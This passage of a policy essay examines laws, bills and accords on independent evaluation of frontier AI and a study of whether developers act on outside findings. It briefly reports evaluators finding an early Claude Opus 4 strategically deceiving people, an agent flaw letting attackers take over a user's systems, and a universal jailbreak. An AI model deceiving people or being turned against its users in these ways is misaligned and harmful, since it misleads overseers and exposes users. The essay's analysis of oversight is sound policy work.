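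Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can try to do so in other ways. The Commission's power to evaluate models applies whether or not the developer has signed, so it is a firmer guarantee than the code, provided that the Commission uses it.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a model, they must also say how far they involved outside evaluators. A developer that involved none can apparently comply by saying so. New York's law is similar, and *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticizes it for letting developers decide almost entirely for themselves how to involve outsiders.

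These laws can still give a voluntary promise some force. Developers' safety policies typically commit them to testing for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If a company's published framework also promises outside evaluation, California can fine it for breaking that promise. The company can drop the promise, but it has to publish its reasons. An outside review found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026).

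An Illinois act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires this (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). These developers include Anthropic and OpenAI.

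The audit requirement begins only on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and developers will have released many more models by then. A compliance audit also does not show whether the tests a company promised to run were any good. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that states were still pursuing regulation six months after the president had warned them not to. Congress could still override their laws before the first audit takes place.

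### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would introduce two different checks. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill went to committee on 23 July and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The first check is a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to developers of frontier models with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

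The second check is more demanding and covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. Judging the framework's adequacy addresses the weakness that the Boeing 737 MAX exposed. The verifier would also examine models that the company uses only internally.

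The bill sets out what happens after each assessment:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
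4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary of the findings and the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The developer and the government receive the report at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it before the government reads it. The verifier must also describe any significant limit on its access. Federal and participating state officials could challenge a redaction as too broad, and a Commerce Department official could then read the full text and rule on the challenge within 30 days. METR had no such reviewer when Anthropic redacted its November reports.

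But the bill requires developers to reply more clearly than it requires them to make corrections. Its section on verification sets fines for developers that refuse access, miss a deadline or misrepresent what they have done, but not for those that reply on time and decline to make a correction. The department could write rules that make some corrections compulsory, and a developer that broke its own published framework could be fined under another section. Otherwise, the main pressure to make corrections would come from the verifier's published criticism.

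The bill is much stronger when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The verifier would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. "Catastrophic" means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The power is broad enough to worry a company on bad terms with the administration, as Anthropic has been. A final order would need a written statement of the facts and reasons behind it.

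The standard verifiers would apply is also looser than it sounds. Risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected damage from catastrophes. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $100 billion and sees a 2% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the model passes. Two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite verdicts because they valued the benefits differently. The people who would suffer the damage might also not be the ones who benefit.

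The fines would weigh much more on a small company than on a large one. At the maximum rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, or about 0.7% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

### The White House's promise

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. They agreed on four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members.

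The outside auditor would assess whether the controls work, which is more useful than checking whether the company followed its own paperwork. The board committee would hear from the auditor and make sure the company dealt with any problems. Directors would then no longer depend on management's account of an evaluation.

However, the two-page accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, governments may eventually want to turn the measures into law. For now, a company that skipped its outside audit would risk only embarrassment if someone noticed.

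Federal testing before release is voluntary too. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order in June let the government examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before their release, but only if developers take part. In a coalition letter in September, ARI (2026) asked the president to publish the framework behind the order. The industry has generally preferred to leave testing to developers' discretion. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes practices for outside assessment "where appropriate", which each developer judges for itself.

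### Do developers respond to what outsiders find?

The best evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

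| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings from tests of an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

A finding counted as adverse only if it suggested a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published frameworks. This was sensible, since a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that the industry's own policies recognise. Fixing the criteria for significant risk in advance made it harder for the researchers to pick findings that suited a conclusion.

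A response counted as adequate only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding. By this definition, 86% of the significant findings had no adequate response.

The researchers also looked for effects on policy and documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. This reflects the limits of the law more than regulators' unwillingness to act, since hardly any government had the power to bind a frontier developer for most of the period. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August, the last month the study covers.

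### What the 86% does and does not measure

Casper and colleagues find limited public evidence that developers respond consistently in ways that others can attribute and verify. They do not conclude that companies ignored 86% of the dangers that outsiders found.

The study counts 25 of 179 significant findings, or 14%, for which companies acted adequately, documented the action and credited the outsider. The share that companies acted on adequately could be much higher, because the study leaves out actions that they didn't document or credit to the outsider.

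| If companies documented and credited this share of their fixes | They acted on this share of findings |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

So the study alone cannot tell us whether companies acted on a seventh of the findings or on all of them.

There are innocent reasons for *d* to be low. A company may not want to publicize a weakness in its safeguards, even after fixing it. It may have found the same problem itself and see no reason to credit anyone else. It may fix dozens of reported jailbreaks with a single improvement to its filters and not name any of them. Developers also replace models so quickly that the next version may solve a problem before an academic paper about the old one appears. Developers had at most about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out.

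Some findings may need no new measure. If an institute shows that a model is very good at hacking, the developer may already have restricted access for that reason. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in September 2026, three months before UK AISI published its Zero Energy result. That case falls outside the study's period, but under a strict rule of attribution, it would count as a failure to respond.

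Other considerations make the result look worse for developers. They publish long system cards and have good reason to publicize fixes, so their silence is at least weak evidence that they often did nothing. The responses they do document may not work. The study also covers only published findings, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work and what becomes public. If a company keeps a damaging result out of an evaluator's report and then does nothing about it, the study doesn't count that case.

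A better test would be to repeat a random sample of the 154 evaluations on the companies' current models. If most of the problems had disappeared, the charge of neglect would be much weaker, although this would not show that outsiders had caused the improvement. Interviews with the evaluators could help establish the cause, since they often know privately what a developer did after receiving their report.

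### When a developer did change something

The clearest documented cases of developers acting on evaluation results involve security flaws. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

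OpenAI also said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes or further training of its filters. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many kinds of forbidden request, and that it had restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

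These accounts meet the two hardest parts of the Belfer definition, because the companies described a specific change and said who had prompted it. But the accounts come from the companies themselves, and an outside reader would be more certain if the institutes had published their own reports of testing the repairs.

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it strategically deceived people at a high rate. Anthropic published that advice in its system card, but said that it had noticed much the same behaviour itself and that the released version had improved. Apollo's finding may have changed what Anthropic did or only confirmed a decision it was already making, so a strict study of whether outside evaluations change developers' decisions could reasonably exclude this case.

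Outsiders can also change how a company tests, as they did with OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment. In that case, OpenAI gave reasons when it rejected a recommendation, which is close to what a duty to reply would require of every developer.

In most of these cases, the developer had invited the tester in and could fix the flaw with a technical repair, without giving up a product. The cases are good evidence that companies will fix flaws they would want to fix anyway, but they provide little evidence of how companies will respond to findings that call for a greater sacrifice, such as delaying a launch or accepting that a model has crossed a threshold, which was the issue between METR and Anthropic.

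### From a reply to a repair

The mildest way to give findings some force is to require developers to respond to them. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations it can't enforce, but the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it and give reasons for any it refuses. A similar rule for AI would have made the Belfer study much easier, because each finding would have had a response on record and researchers could have counted refusals instead of guessing what a missing response meant.

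A developer's written response does not show that a fix worked, so someone has to test again. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment to reproduce a finding or check a fix. The second test should include new variants of the original problem. If an evaluator reports ten jailbreak prompts, the developer can block those ten without fixing the underlying weakness, which only new prompts of the same kind would reveal.

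A stricter approach is to make testing a condition of release. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a compulsory federal testing programme, which would include classified tests and blind evaluations. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that developers would have to hand over any material requested, including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release an advanced model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

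Requiring developers to submit to government testing would almost completely solve the problem of access. It would also give one part of the government a copy of the industry's most valuable secrets and a say in every launch, when the existing federal centre has a small budget and no permanent director. Even then, a developer could cooperate fully, get a bad result and still release a dangerous model, unless the law also defined what counts as failing.

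The House bill spreads the work among private verifiers instead. The Foundation for American Innovation supports it because it avoids writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for independent verification and draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into the field. Giving verifiers a reliable source of income other than the developers could help.

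But under the bill, each developer would choose its own licensed verifier, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors under the system that failed. The bill's main safeguard is that the Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The department would also set rules on conflicts of interest and require verifiers to disclose their sources of income.

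The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason to be strict, but perhaps not a very strong one. Like a generous credit rating agency, a lenient verifier could keep its licence and its clients for years. A nervous verifier could protect itself by recommending many corrections after every assessment, so that it could always say it had given a warning. The department could reduce both problems by ordering repeat assessments at random, and not only after something had gone wrong. Assigning verifiers at random would help more, but the bill does not provide for it.

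The department also needs oversight. The bill would put a new under secretary, appointed by the commerce secretary, in charge of licensing, so the political pressures that affect CAISI could also determine who gets a licence. It would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry. The nonprofit overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose would be more independent of the president, but the government would still have to approve its standards.

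### Whom would a weak mandate protect?

Some supporters of outside evaluation are wary of these laws. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's voluntary arrangements with evaluators will create meaningful oversight.

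In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024 and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Because the law left employers to decide whether their tools were covered, the researchers couldn't tell which of the rest were breaking it and which were exempt. Europe's exception for models "similarly safe or safer" than existing ones could create the same uncertainty, unless developers have to publish their reasons for using it.

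A narrow mandate can also protect a company. The FRONTIER Act covers only catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass every assessment while its model made fraud easier or treated job applicants unfairly. Limiting one law to catastrophic risks is defensible, since the same verifiers are unlikely to be experts in both bioweapons and discrimination. But a company could advertise that a federally licensed verifier had approved its safety, and customers may not realize how little the approval covered.

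The bill protects the verifiers more directly. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury resulting from the verifier's wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that followed its legal obligations and the department's rules could not be guilty of it. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, since one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt them. But victims would have no claim against a careless verifier, so its main reason to be thorough would be keeping its licence. A cap on damages would keep some of the legal pressure to be thorough and still let firms survive a mistake.

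A law could also require evaluations before reliable methods exist. OpenAI has proposed its own federal framework, which includes outside audits and would tie government purchasing to developers' compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the framework's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) likewise cites the difficulty of building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and the lack of agreement on which risks matter most. If a law requires auditors to judge safety before anyone knows how, they will probably measure what they can and report the result as a judgment of safety.

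Legislators can impose some obligations before the science is finished, provided they choose the first ones carefully. They could begin with duties that need no new methods, such as giving a qualified evaluator access to the final model, disclosing who refused or limited a test, and publicly answering each adverse finding by a fixed date. Tests of hacking skill, which evaluators can already repeat and grade, could follow, and a general certificate of safety would have to come last.
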